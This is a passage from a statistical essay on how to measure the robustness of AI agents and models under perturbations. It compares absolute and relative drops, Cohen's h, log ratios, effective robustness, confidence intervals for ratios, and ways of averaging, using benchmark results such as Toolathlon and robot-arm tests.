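The Toolathlon results partly support this objection. The five models with the highest baselines lost 6.3 points on average and the other five lost 6.9, so the loss in points barely depended on the baseline. The relative drops averaged 20% for the first five and 40% for the others. The weaker models did keep a smaller share of their successes, but the relative drop on this benchmark mostly reflects which models had low baselines.

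Dividing can still make a weak model look robust. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) compares small image classifiers on medical pictures. When retinal scans were corrupted, ABMIL's score fell from 0.219 to 0.217 and ZACH-ViT's from 0.304 to 0.255. ABMIL kept 99% of its score and ZACH-ViT 84%, although ZACH-ViT was better on both sets of images. A model that has learned little from the details of an image loses little when they are corrupted. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors, claims that relative robustness is "independent of absolute performance" and therefore suits comparisons between models, but it reports a linear relationship between the two in its own data. Dividing adjusts for the scale of the baseline, but not for other reasons why better models may be more or less robust.

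When the metric measures error rather than success, dividing by the baseline penalizes systems that do well on clean data. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 21 forecasting models faulty data, such as readings from a drifting sensor, and measured their squared error. N-BEATS, the most accurate model on clean data, went from 0.449 to 21.59. FEDformer, one of the least accurate, went from 1.072 to 24.29. N-BEATS had the smaller increase and the smaller final error. But because its clean error was so small, its error grew by a factor of 54.6 on average across the datasets, compared with 22.6 for FEDformer. Zhao and colleagues point out this problem and report the absolute and relative figures side by side.

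The choice also affects one of their main findings. They report that models with better clean accuracy tend to be less robust, with a rank correlation of −0.54, where robustness means a small relative increase in error. Using their published averages, ranking the models by the ratio of faulty to clean error gives a correlation of −0.48 with clean accuracy, close to their result. Ranking them by the increase in error gives 0.04, which is practically no relationship. The general tendency therefore depends on dividing by the baseline, although the three large pretrained models in the study had the worst results on both measures.

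### Which question each measure answers

Someone who runs an agent on 1,000 tasks a day needs the absolute drop to plan for failures. At the Toolathlon rates, the perturbations would make Kimi-K3 fail 90 more tasks a day and Qwen3.8-Max 49 more. As in the earlier comparison of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K3, the perturbed scores (here 23.0 and 7.1) matter most to a buyer, and the relative drop matters most to a developer.

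An old argument in medical statistics supports this last use. *Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2022) retells it from a 1958 paper in which Sheps, a physician and biostatistician, asked how to express the harm done by smoking. If smoking saves nobody's life, the relative drop in survival is the share of would-be survivors it kills. The relative rise in deaths has no such meaning. Entomologists had used the relative drop in survival for insect sprays since 1925. By the same reasoning, the relative drop in an AI agent's successes is the share of would-be successes that the perturbation breaks. This is a good reason to divide by successes instead of failures when one wants to know that share.

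The argument assumes that the perturbation never turns a failure into a success, which is often false for AI systems. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks normally and 60 under perturbation, a relative drop of 25%. If 5 of those 60 are tasks it failed before, it lost 25 of its original 80 successes, or 31%. These changes are easy to count in a paired design, which runs the same tasks with and without the perturbation. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) counts changes in both directions because a model sometimes writes wrong code for the original request and correct code for the altered one.

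The relative drop might also help with forecasting. According to *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), the share of successes that survive a harmful change is the same in two groups if the factors that make a case vulnerable are equally common in both and unrelated to baseline risk. A tester could then forecast a system's score on new tasks by multiplying its baseline there by the percentage of its score it kept on old ones. Kimi-K3 kept 97.5% of its score on APEX-Agents, which gives a forecast of 31.2 on Toolathlon, but its actual score was 23.0. Subtracting the one point it lost on APEX-Agents would have given 31.0, which is about as far off. Across the ten models, the robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated.

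### The performance drop rate

The performance drop rate of Zhu and colleagues is still in use. It is the relative drop (1 − P/B) under another name, and a negative value means the altered prompt improved the result.

Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, object to using the drop rate for ordinary variations such as typos, capital letters and paraphrases. Deliberate attacks nearly always lower scores, but these variations can also raise them. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 has a drop rate of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 has a drop rate of −700%. In a dataset with one of each, the average would be about −306%, which looks like a huge improvement although the two changes cancel. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) ignores the sign when it adds the drop rate to a summary of risk, so the rise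 counts as eight times as much instability as the fall.

The second objection is that the formula divides by zero if the model gets the original question wrong and some of the variants right. Researchers leave such questions out of the average. When every answer is scored as either right or wrong, these are the only questions on which a perturbation can help, so the average includes all of the harm and none of the benefit.

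A hypothetical model is tested on ten questions with five variants each. It gets five of the original questions right and answers 80% of the variants of each correctly. It gets the other five wrong but answers 20% of their variants correctly. Its accuracy is 50% on both the originals and the variants. The drop rate is 20% for each of the first five questions and undefined for the other five, because their baseline is zero. The average drop rate, taken over the questions where it is defined, is therefore 20%.

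This happens only if researchers compute the rate for each question and then average the rates. Dividing total perturbed accuracy by total original accuracy correctly gives no change here. When Xu and colleagues study single tasks, they compromise by dividing each task's change by the model's mean normal score over all tasks. A failed task then doesn't make the divisor zero, as long as the model solves at least one other task.

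### Cohen's h

Ackerman and colleagues propose a measure from the psychologist Jacob Cohen instead. With both scores as fractions between 0 and 1,

h = 2·arcsin(√P) − 2·arcsin(√B)

Cohen's h ranges from −π to π, and dividing it by π makes it run from −1 to 1. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 then gives −0.5, and the reverse rise gives 0.5. A zero baseline causes no problem. In the example with ten questions, the first five each score −0.295 and the other five each score 0.295, so the average is zero, as it should be.

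The formula uses the arcsine because a success rate varies more from sample to sample near 50% than near 0% or 100%, so a difference of a given size is harder to detect near the middle of the scale. The arcsine stretches the two ends of the scale so that equal values of h are about equally detectable with the same number of trials. A fall from 100% to 80% gives an absolute h of 0.295, and a fall from 80% to 60% gives 0.141. A system at 80% would have to drop to about 36% to match the first fall.

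Cohen's h is therefore a good measure of how clearly a change stands out from noise, but not of how much the change matters. A system that falls from 100% to 80% and one that falls from 20% to 0% get the same value, although the first lost a fifth of its successes and the second lost them all. Conventional labels (an unnormalised h between 0.2 and 0.5 is "small") make h easier to interpret, and Ackerman and colleagues count them as an advantage. But a change labelled "small" may still have serious consequences in a hospital.

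They also report the average size of h with the sign ignored. On a set of factual questions, Llama3-Instruct (70B)'s accuracy fell from 37% to 33%. Its average normalised h was only −0.04 because most of the individual changes cancelled out, but their average size was 0.15. A user who asks one question one way would notice those changes, even though the overall accuracy hardly changed.

### The log ratio

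Another way to treat rises and falls equally is to take the logarithm of the ratio, ln(P/B). The fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives −2.08 and the rise gives 2.08. The log ratios of successive changes also add up to the log ratio of the total change. If one perturbation reduces a score from 80 to 60 and a second reduces it to 45, each causes a relative drop of 25%, but the total drop is 44%, not 50%. Each log ratio is −0.29, and the total is −0.58. Brauen, Erpf and Wasem (2020), in *On Absolute and Relative Change*, cite a 1985 proof that no other measure of relative change has both properties and also agrees with the ordinary relative change when changes are small.

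When each system has a single pair of scores, the log ratio always ranks systems the same way as the relative drop, because both depend only on P/B. It therefore doesn't solve the problem of low baselines, though it does fix the averaging of rises and falls. It is also undefined when either score is zero.

A common fix is to add a small constant to both scores. *Physical disturbance expands the climatic envelope of annual plant dominance* (2026), a field study in ecology, added one percentage point to plant cover before taking logarithms, because sites with almost no plants had produced enormous ratios. It also reported the plain differences. The choice of constant can matter a lot. An agent that falls from 12% to zero gets a log ratio of −2.6 with a constant of 1 point and −4.8 with a constant of 0.1. Large constants make the measure behave like subtraction. Adding 12 points to every Toolathlon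 score is just enough to make Kimi-K3 look less robust than Qwen3.8-Max again.

Brauen and colleagues suggest dividing the change by the square root of the baseline as a compromise, though they say the right position between absolute and relative change depends heavily on context. Their method gives a loss of 1.59 for Kimi-K3 and 1.41 for Qwen3.8-Max, so Qwen3.8-Max looks more robust, as it does with subtraction. The result is hard to explain because its unit is the square root of a point.

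### The CHAOS score

Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHAOS*, tested how well models answer questions about charts when the image is blurred, faded or stained, or the question contains typos. They wanted a score that combines the relative loss with the remaining accuracy. For each level of severity it is

R = 1 − (1 − P) / ((P/B)² + 1/B)

and they average R over the levels. For the same loss in points, they wanted the model with the lower baseline to score worse. This works over part of the range. A fall from 80% to 70% scores 0.85, and a fall from 60% to 50% scores 0.79.

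The formula stops working for weaker models, where a fall from 20% to 10% scores 0.83. The paper gives 1 as the score for no loss and 0 for complete failure, but the formula doesn't produce those values in either case. If P is zero, R equals 1 − B, so a model that falls from 12% to zero scores 0.88, higher than the 0.83 for a model that stays at 40% throughout. The published score for GPT-4o on altered images, 79.50, follows from the formula as printed, so this is not just a misprint. The general-purpose models in the study had clean scores of 60% to 88%, where the problem is less visible. On an agent benchmark with baselines like Toolathlon's, models that failed completely would still get high scores.

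### Effective robustness

All of these measures use a fixed formula to decide how large a loss to expect at a given baseline. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, estimated it from data. They tested 204 image classifiers on ordinary photographs and on photographs from other sources. For models without special robustness training, accuracy on the first set predicted accuracy on the second very closely. They fitted a line to these models and defined effective robustness as the distance above it:

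effective robustness = P − β(B)

Here β(B) is the accuracy that the line predicts for a model with baseline B. They fitted the line on a logit scale, ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), which stretches the ends of the accuracy range much as the arcsine does. A model with no special robustness scores about zero whether its baseline accuracy is low or high. A classifier trained on 11,000 image categories scored 2.1 points, one of the better results.

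Comparing each system's score with the score expected for its baseline deals with the baseline more convincingly than any formula does, but it requires many comparable systems. In a rough version for Toolathlon, using a straight line fitted to the ten models, Kimi-K3 is 2.7 points below its expected score and Qwen3.8-Max is 2.2 points above. Ten models are too few to rely on, and adding an eleventh could move the line.

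The method also needs a trend to measure from. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) notes that some changes in the data produce no linear trend. Deliberate attacks are one example, because ordinary models have almost no resistance to them, however accurate the models are. On APEX-Agents, the ten models scatter widely around any line.

A bad model can also have a high value. On a test with neighbouring video frames, classifiers trained to resist attacks were 6.7 points above the line on average, but the training had also lowered their ordinary accuracy. The perturbed accuracy of the ResNet-50 versions was 8.5 points lower than that of the same network without the training. Taori and colleagues therefore consider a method useful only if it improves both the perturbed accuracy and the distance from the line.

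The measures split evenly enough on Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Max that a researcher could support either conclusion:

| Measure | Kimi-K3 (32.0 → 23.0) | Qwen3.8-Max (12.0 → 7.1) | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 9.0 points | 4.9 points | Qwen3.8-Max |
| Relative drop | 28.1% | 40.8% | Kimi-K3 |
| Cohen's h, not normalised | −0.20 | −0.17 | Qwen3.8-Max |
| Log ratio | −0.33 | −0.52 | Kimi-K3 |
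| CHAOS score | 0.79 | 0.89 | Qwen3.8-Max |
| Distance from the line | −2.7 points | +2.2 points | Qwen3.8-Max |

### When the choice matters less

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) found similar trends with three quite different measures. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, each in 24 versions that differed in wording, number of examples, random noise and sampling temperature. Their main measure was the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer all 24 times. The other two were how much the scores varied between versions and the performance drop rate. By both the main measure and the drop rate, film reviews were the most robust dataset and graduate-level science questions were the least.

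That is evidence that some conclusions hold under a different measure. But the differences between these datasets were so large that almost any measure would separate them. The models averaged 97% on the film reviews and 45% on the science questions. The agreement also concerns datasets, while a buyer usually has to choose between models with much closer results. The prompt changes were mild, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not extend to strong attacks or to agents that use tools. Anyone reusing their drop rate should also check the formula, because the paper prints it with the original score divided by the perturbed one.

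*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), by contrast, found that the ranking of different kinds of perturbation depended on the metric. It compared their effects on language models' behaviour and on the models' internal activity.

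## How do noisy baselines and averaging distort the percentage?

In the tests by Xu and colleagues, Qwen3.8-Max's baseline of 12.0 on Toolathlon comes from one pass-or-fail run of each of 25 tasks, so it means three solved tasks and can only change in steps of 4 points. Suppose the model had solved one task fewer or one more, with the same perturbed score:

| Tasks solved unperturbed | Baseline | Perturbed | Relative drop |
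|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 25 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 11% |
| 3 of 25 (actual result) | 12.0 | 7.1 | 41% |
| 4 of 25 | 16.0 | 7.1 | 56% |

Qwen3.8-Max would have had the smallest relative drop of the ten models if it had solved two tasks, and would have tied with GLM-5.2 for the largest if it had solved four.

The perturbed score is steadier because it averages about 300 episodes, 12 for each task. But all 12 kinds of perturbation share the same baseline run. If the model scored high by chance in that run, all 12 relative drops are too large, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the model is fragile.

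A noisy baseline also raises the percentage on average. If the baseline is equally likely to come out as 8 or 16, a perturbed score of 7.1 gives 89% half the time and 44% the other half. Those percentages average 67%, although 7.1 is 59% of the average baseline, 12. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios*, a statistical guide for researchers, that this bias shrinks as the sample grows.

### How much identical runs differ

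*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much an agent's score varies across repeated runs of the same setup. The study combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of each combination were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart.

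Setting the temperature to zero did not help. A model should then always choose the likeliest next word, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests still make runs differ. With one scaffold, Qwen3-32B averaged 22.3% over ten runs at temperature zero, with scores from 19.8% to 25.2%. A tester who happened to get the best run as the baseline and the worst as the perturbed run would report that the model kept 79% of its baseline score, a relative drop of 21%, even if the perturbation had no effect.

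Looking only at tasks that the baseline run solved makes this problem worse. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving every task and a perturbation has no effect. The agent solves about half the tasks in the baseline run and about half of those in the perturbed run, so it seems to have lost 50% of its successes. Testers who count lost successes therefore need a second unperturbed run to show how many the agent loses without a perturbation. Xu and colleagues examined 30 failures of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in detail, all on tasks that it had solved in its single unperturbed run, so some of those failures may be due to chance.

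### The margin of error of a ratio

The usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty is its standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. For a success rate B from n tasks with one run each, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives

SE(B) = √(B(1 − B) / n)

For the ratio R = P/B of a perturbed score to a baseline, Franz gives an approximation known as the Taylor or delta method:

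SE(R) ≈ R × √( SE(P)²/P² + SE(B)²/B² − 2·Cov(P, B)/(P·B) )

The first two terms are the squared relative errors of the two scores. The last term contains the scores' covariance, which is positive if tasks that are hard in one condition also tend to be hard in the other. In a paired design, this term makes the ratio less noisy, because some of the luck in choosing easy or hard tasks affects both scores and cancels.

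The agent from the previous section completes 80 of 100 tasks normally and 60 under perturbation, including 5 that it had failed before. The standard errors of the two scores are 4.0 and 4.9 points. If the scores came from different sets of tasks, the covariance would be zero and the 95% confidence interval for the percentage of baseline would be 61–89%. With the same tasks in both conditions, the agent completed 55 both times, compared with the 48 expected if the results were unrelated (80% of 60). The covariance is then (0.55 − 0.48)/100 = 0.0007, and the interval narrows to 63–87%.

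Pairing needs no extra runs, but the gain is modest because it cancels only differences in task difficulty, not the randomness in each run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models and found that randomness between runs was usually larger once the comparison was paired. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired test could detect a difference between two typical models only if it was at least 11 points. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing together with averaging over many runs reduced it to between 2 and 4. Pairing may help more in a robustness test, because task difficulty probably varies less between a model's perturbed and unperturbed runs than between two different models.

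Which kinds of noise matter depends on the claim. The claim that perturbations make Qwen3.8-Max do worse on the 25 tested tasks is uncertain only because results vary between runs. A claim about office software tasks in general also depends on which tasks the researchers tested, and rerunning the same tasks doesn't reduce that uncertainty. On Toolathlon, Xu and colleagues used the 25 of 79 tasks for which every required run finished within their computing budget. The formulas assume a random sample of tasks, so they don't account for any bias from this selection.

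### When the baseline is close to zero

The approximate formula always gives a finite interval, even when the baseline is so uncertain that it could be almost zero and the ratio could be enormous. Fieller's method, from the 1940s, handles this case properly. For each possible ratio R, it tests whether P − R × B differs from zero by more than noise would explain. The confidence interval contains the values of R for which it does not.

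For the agent with 100 tasks, Fieller's interval runs from 64% to 87%, almost the same as the approximation. For Qwen3.8-Max on Toolathlon, Fieller's interval has no finite limits. A 95% Fieller interval is finite only if the baseline differs significantly from zero, and this baseline of 12.0 has a standard error of 6.5, so it is less than two standard errors above zero.

Franz cites a proof that any method which always gives finite limits can be arbitrarily far from its stated confidence level, so an infinite interval is not a defect in the method. In one published study, Fieller's upper limit was 498 and all the other methods gave limits below 10.

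The bell-curve approximation behind Fieller's method is crude with three successes. An exact binomial calculation puts the baseline between 2.5% and 31%, a range still far too wide to give a useful percentage.

The paired bootstrap does not require a bell curve. A computer draws 25 tasks at random from the original 25, allowing repeats, and keeps all the baseline and perturbed runs of each drawn task together. It then divides the average score across the perturbed runs by the average across the baseline runs, and repeats both steps several thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these ratios.

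This also fails for Qwen3.8-Max. About 4% of the random draws (0.88 to the power of 25) contain none of the three solved tasks, so their baseline is zero and the ratio is undefined. Leaving those draws out would hide the problem, because 4% is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end.

Franz recommends the approximate formula or an ordinary bootstrap only when the standard error of the baseline is less than a third of the baseline. For noisier baselines, Franz recommends Fieller's method or a special bootstrap that resamples Fieller's test statistic instead of the ratio. With fewer than 15 pairs, even the special bootstrap's intervals are slightly too narrow. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) recommends the approximate formula with a small correction for bias because it is simpler, although Fieller's method was more accurate for some small samples in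 the paper's simulations.

The percentage's margin of error should account for noise in both the baseline and the perturbed score. Dividing the perturbed score's margin of error by the baseline treats the baseline as exact. Franz found that this shortcut fails when the baseline is noisier than the perturbed score, which is probably the case for Qwen3.8-Max. Xu and colleagues used a bootstrap over tasks to put intervals on the correlations between kinds of perturbation, but their main table gives the relative drops without intervals.

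### How many baseline runs are enough?

Franz's limit of one third gives a minimum. For a success rate B measured over N unperturbed episodes, the standard error as a share of the baseline is √((1 − B)/(B × N)). It is below a third if

N > 9 × (1 − B) / B

For a baseline of 12%, this is 9 × 0.88/0.12 = 66 episodes, so a test with 25 tasks needs three unperturbed runs of each. For Xu and colleagues, this would have meant two more unperturbed runs per task, raising the total only from 13 to 15.

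Three runs make the baseline stable enough for a valid interval, but the interval will still be wide. For a precise percentage, the requirements rise quickly as the baseline falls. This table gives the number of unperturbed runs of a 25-task test:

| Baseline | Minimum for a valid interval | Baseline known to within a fifth | Baseline known to within a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 4 |
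| 32% | 1 | 9 | 33 |
| 12% | 3 | 29 | 113 |

"Within a tenth" means that the 95% margin of error is a tenth of the baseline, so a baseline of 12% would lie between about 10.8% and 13.2%. A perturbed score of 7.1% would then be between 54% and 66% of the baseline, before counting the uncertainty in the 7.1%. Running a benchmark 113 times to get that precision is impractical, so with a baseline this low, it makes more sense to choose easier tasks or report the two raw scores.

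The table treats every episode as independent. That is cautious for a claim about those 25 tasks, because tasks that the agent always solves or always fails add no randomness between runs. But it understates the uncertainty of a claim about similar tasks in general, because ten runs of one task provide less information than one run of each of ten tasks. Miller considers a case in which the chance of success varies evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%. Running every task twice removes a third of the variance of the average score, and running it four times removes half, but no number of reruns can remove more than two thirds. After about four runs per task, money is usually better spent on adding new tasks.

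Most researchers use too few runs to show that a small drop is real. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point change on their 500 tasks takes about 9 runs and a 1-point change about 36, since halving the change quadruples the number of runs needed. If the baseline is 22%, a 2-point drop is a relative drop of 9%, so even 9 runs of 500 tasks would often miss a smaller relative drop.

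### Capping the ratio at 1

Rabanser and colleagues cap their ratios at 1. The cap may be reasonable in an overall robustness score, where a gain from rewording requests shouldn't offset a loss from failing tools. But it discards useful information. If an agent does much better after a change in data format, the original format was probably hurting its performance.

The cap also biases the average downward, because it lowers ratios above 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a perturbation has no effect on an agent with a baseline of exactly 50%, and the perturbed score is equally likely to be 45%, 50% or 55%. The ratios are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 1.0. With the cap they are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.97.

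If the noise follows a bell curve, the average shortfall is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the ratio. This penalises weaker agents, as results from Bjarnason and colleagues show. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. Qwen3-32B, in the example at temperature zero, averaged 22.3% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If each had one baseline run and one run under a perturbation that had no effect, their average capped scores would be about 0.99 and 0.95, so Devstral-2 would wrongly look more robust. Using more runs per score reduces the shortfall, but averaging over more agents or more kinds of perturbation doesn't remove it, because every capped score is biased downward.

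Many published scores are at the cap of 1.00. The researchers' public dashboard gives each agent three ratios, for faults, structural changes and reworded prompts. On Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, 17 of the 39 scores are 1.00. These include 7 of 13 for faults, 9 of 13 for structural changes and 1 of 13 for rewording. On its *Robustness on GAIA*, 8 of 36 scores are 1.00. Some of these scores may be slightly below 1 before rounding, and the others may be anything from a tie with the unperturbed run to a large improvement on it.

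Rabanser and colleagues call for benchmarks that test faults and structural changes more thoroughly. Harder perturbations would help, and so would publishing the uncapped ratios. The agent with the lowest accuracy on the τ-bench page, 32.1%, scores 1.00 for faults and for rewording but 0.72 for structural changes. Uncapped ratios would help a reader judge whether faults really don't affect this agent or its scores are just very noisy.

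### Averaging before or after dividing

A researcher with results from several tasks or models can average the scores and then divide, or divide each pair of scores and then average the ratios. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks 100 times each in both conditions:

| | Unperturbed successes | Perturbed successes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 90 | 81 | 10% |
| Task B | 10 | 5 | 50% |
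| Total | 100 | 86 | 14% |

The average of the two relative drops is 30%, but the agent lost only 14% of its successes overall. The figures differ because averaging the drops weights both tasks equally, while dividing total successes lost by total unperturbed successes gives Task A nine times the weight of Task B, since it had nine times as many successes in the unperturbed run.

The same thing happens with averages across models. The 26.4% drop that Xu and colleagues report for Toolathlon is calculated from the ten models' average scores. Averaging the ten models' separate relative drops gives 29.9%, which is higher because models with low baselines lost larger shares and this method weights every model equally. On APEX-Agents, where there was no such pattern, the two figures are 21.8% and 21.6%. Toolathlon shows the larger drop with both methods, but the gap between the benchmarks is 4.6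 points with the first and 8.3 with the second.

For a single agent's tasks, dividing the totals is nearly always better than averaging the ratios, because the result describes successes the agent actually lost. For a group of models, the average of the ratios describes the typical model, which may well be what a researcher wants. But it gives a noisy figure like Qwen3.8-Max's 41% the same weight as figures from models that solved more tasks.

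Averages of ratios are also very sensitive to small denominators. In Franz's simulations, the average of the ratios was biased and much more variable than the ratio of the averages, and its confidence intervals became less accurate as the sample grew. Xu and colleagues had a related problem when they divided the length of each perturbed run by that of the matching normal run. In runs with incorrect information, the median ratio for input tokens (the pieces of text the model reads) was 0.92, but the mean was close to 2 because a few agents got stuck in loops. They therefore used medians as their main summary.

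### The geometric mean

Computer engineers argued about how to average ratios in the 1980s. They compared machines by timing a set of programs on each one and dividing the times by those of a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the ordinary average of these ratios leads to wrong conclusions and that engineers should use the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n ratios.

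*Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) has an example of how the ordinary average of ratios can mislead. Computer 1 takes 1 second for one program and 1,000 seconds for another, and Computer 2 takes 10 and 100 seconds. Relative to Computer 1, Computer 2's times are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05, so Computer 2 seems about five times slower. Relative to Computer 2, Computer 1's times are 0.1 and 10, which have the same average, so Computer 1 seems about five times slower. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, so the comparison no longer depends on which computer is the reference.

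Smith accepted that the geometric mean is consistent but called it "consistently wrong". Computer 1 needs 1,001 seconds to run both programs and Computer 2 needs 110, so they are not equally fast. Smith also reworked an example from Fleming and Wallace's own paper, in which one program makes up 60% of the workload and another 40%. Processor Y was the fastest of three processors by weighted geometric mean (23.0 against 26.4 and 30.3) but the slowest by weighted average time (38 against 28 and 32). Smith proposed adding up the times and then dividing by the reference machine's total.

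The case for the geometric mean is weaker in robustness testing, because the unperturbed run is the obvious reference and there is little reason to change it. The geometric mean is the average of the log ratios from the previous section, converted back into a percentage, so it shares their advantage that a halving and a doubling cancel out. If one task's score halves and another's doubles, the geometric mean of the ratios is 100%, while the ordinary average is 125%. But Smith's objection still applies, because the geometric mean doesn't correspond to any number of completed tasks. For the ten models on Toolathlon, it gives a relative drop of 31.4%, larger than either of the other averages.

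Zeros make the geometric mean unusable for many agent tests. If a perturbation leaves nine tasks unaffected but makes the agent always fail the tenth, the geometric mean is 0%. If the agent instead keeps 1% of its baseline score on the tenth task, the geometric mean is 63%. Leaving out tasks with a perturbed score of zero would remove the worst failures, and adding a small constant has the same drawback as with log ratios. With a single pass-or-fail run per task, as on Toolathlon, every score is 0 or 1, so a researcher should add up the successes in each condition and divide the perturbed total by the baseline total.

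## Can metrics with different units share one chart or one score?

Metrics with different units can share a chart, as long as readers compare each metric with itself under different perturbations. Comparing one metric with another is less safe, because dividing by the baseline removes the units but doesn't make equal percentages equally important. For example, if a grid agent survives 10% fewer steps, the blackout comes sooner, while a robot arm that moves with 10% more jerk (the rate at which its acceleration changes) may wear out its joints a little faster.

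Percentages don't put physical changes on a common scale either. If a robot makes the same movement in 10% less time, its path length stays the same but its jerk rises by 37%, because jerk grows with the cube of speed (1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37). Inverting a metric so that higher is always better also changes the percentage. For example, a robot that takes 25% longer to finish a task works at a 20% lower speed.

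### Reward per action in the grid study

The percentage chart by Tjhay and colleagues makes it easy to see that the learned attacks did by far the most harm. Under them, total reward, steps survived and reward per action all fell below 30% of baseline. Under the random faults, total reward and steps survived mostly stayed above 90%, except at the highest setting, where a new fault appeared at every step. Both also stayed above 90% under the small calculated distortions, which use estimated gradients to make the agent's best action look less attractive.

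Reward per action is harder to interpret. Its formula leaves out the steps at which the agent chose to do nothing:

reward per action = total reward / number of steps at which the agent acted

The researchers included reward per action because a perturbation can provoke unnecessary actions, which often cost money, without lowering the reward or causing a blackout. The metric was useful under the random faults, where it was much lower than normal while total reward mostly held up. The agent was therefore taking more actions to earn about the same reward.

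Under the gradient-based distortions, reward per action rose above 120% of baseline, and Tjhay and colleagues take this as further evidence of the agent's resilience. But the percentage depends on two changes:

percentage for reward per action = 100 × (percentage for reward) / (percentage for number of actions)

If reward falls by 5% and the number of actions falls by 21%, reward per action rises to 120% of baseline (100 × 95/79), even though the agent has earned less. When reward is at 90% to 100% of baseline, a bar at 120% means the agent took only 75% to 83% of its usual number of actions.

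Taking fewer actions is more efficient if the missing ones were unnecessary, but risky if some of them would have relieved an overloaded line. The second case is quite possible because the distortions target the agent's best action. Reward and survival stayed high, which is the evidence for resilience, and the 120% adds little to it. An attack that almost stopped the agent from acting could produce the tallest bar in the chart if the grid survived for a while.

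The bars for the learned attacks also don't show how often the agent acted. If all three were at 25%, for example, the agent would have taken as many actions as in a normal episode but in a quarter of the steps, which is four times as often.

Companies that run online experiments have the same trouble with ratios. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in which Microsoft moved a block of links higher up the MSN.com home page. Clicks on the block rose by 74%, but the number of times users saw it rose by 200%, so the click-through rate, which is clicks divided by views, fell by 40%. Revenue went up, and the team judged the test a success. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (2024) similarly warns that likes per video played can fall when both likes and plays increase.

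*Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) explains that a ratio is simple to interpret only if the change under test doesn't affect its denominator. Otherwise, it recommends studying the numerator and denominator separately. Perturbations can change how often an agent acts, so the grid chart would be easier to read if it showed actions per 1,000 steps instead of reward per action.

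### Robots that succeed in different ways

Percentages of several metrics can still reveal things that a success rate misses. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, tested three models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. A simulated arm moved objects on a table, in up to four sets of ten tasks. The researchers varied seven things, including the camera position, the lighting, the wording of the instruction and the robot's starting position. For each task they calculated the percentage change in the average of each metric, and then took the median over the ten tasks in a set. These are the results of two models on one set after the camera moved:

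| Metric | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98.8% → 69.7% | 99.2% → 68.0% |
| Duration | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Path length of the hand | +6.1% | −3.0% |
| Mean jerk of the hand | +24.1% | +3.2% |
| Total gripper movement | +37.8% | +2.5% |

The two models look equally robust by success rate, but π0.5 became slower and jerkier and opened and closed its gripper much more. The increase in gripper movement was statistically significant in nine of the ten tasks for π0.5 and in none for VLANeXt. Extra gripper movement can mean the robot is dropping things and picking them up again, as π0.5 does with a bowl in one run that counts as a success.

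The success rate does carry some of this information. Across 63 combinations of model, task set and perturbation, larger drops in success tended to go with larger increases in gripper movement (rank correlation 0.56) and duration (0.52). Path length changed little in most tests and showed no such link (−0.03).

### Leaving out the failed runs

All these percentage changes come from successful runs only. Nearly every run of the two models succeeded with the original camera position, but after the camera was moved, only 524 of π0.5's 752 runs and 511 of VLANeXt's succeeded. The perturbation therefore changes which runs enter the average, as well as what happens in them.

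Suppose a robot makes 100 unperturbed runs. In 80 it grasps the bowl at once and finishes in 10 seconds. In the other 20 it drops the bowl, picks it up again and finishes in 20 seconds. The average is 12 seconds. A perturbation then makes the robot fail whenever it drops the bowl, and has no other effect. The 80 remaining successes average 10 seconds, so duration appears to have improved by 17% even though the success rate fell from 100% to 80%.

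Higham and colleagues raise this possibility. Several perturbations made successful runs more alike than unperturbed ones, and the researchers suggest that runs with a clumsy recovery may have turned into failures. The problem is probably modest for the comparison in the table, because both models lost about the same share of runs. It is more serious for the third model, OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded in only 148 of 700 runs when the robot started from a different position. Those 148 runs may have been unusually easy.

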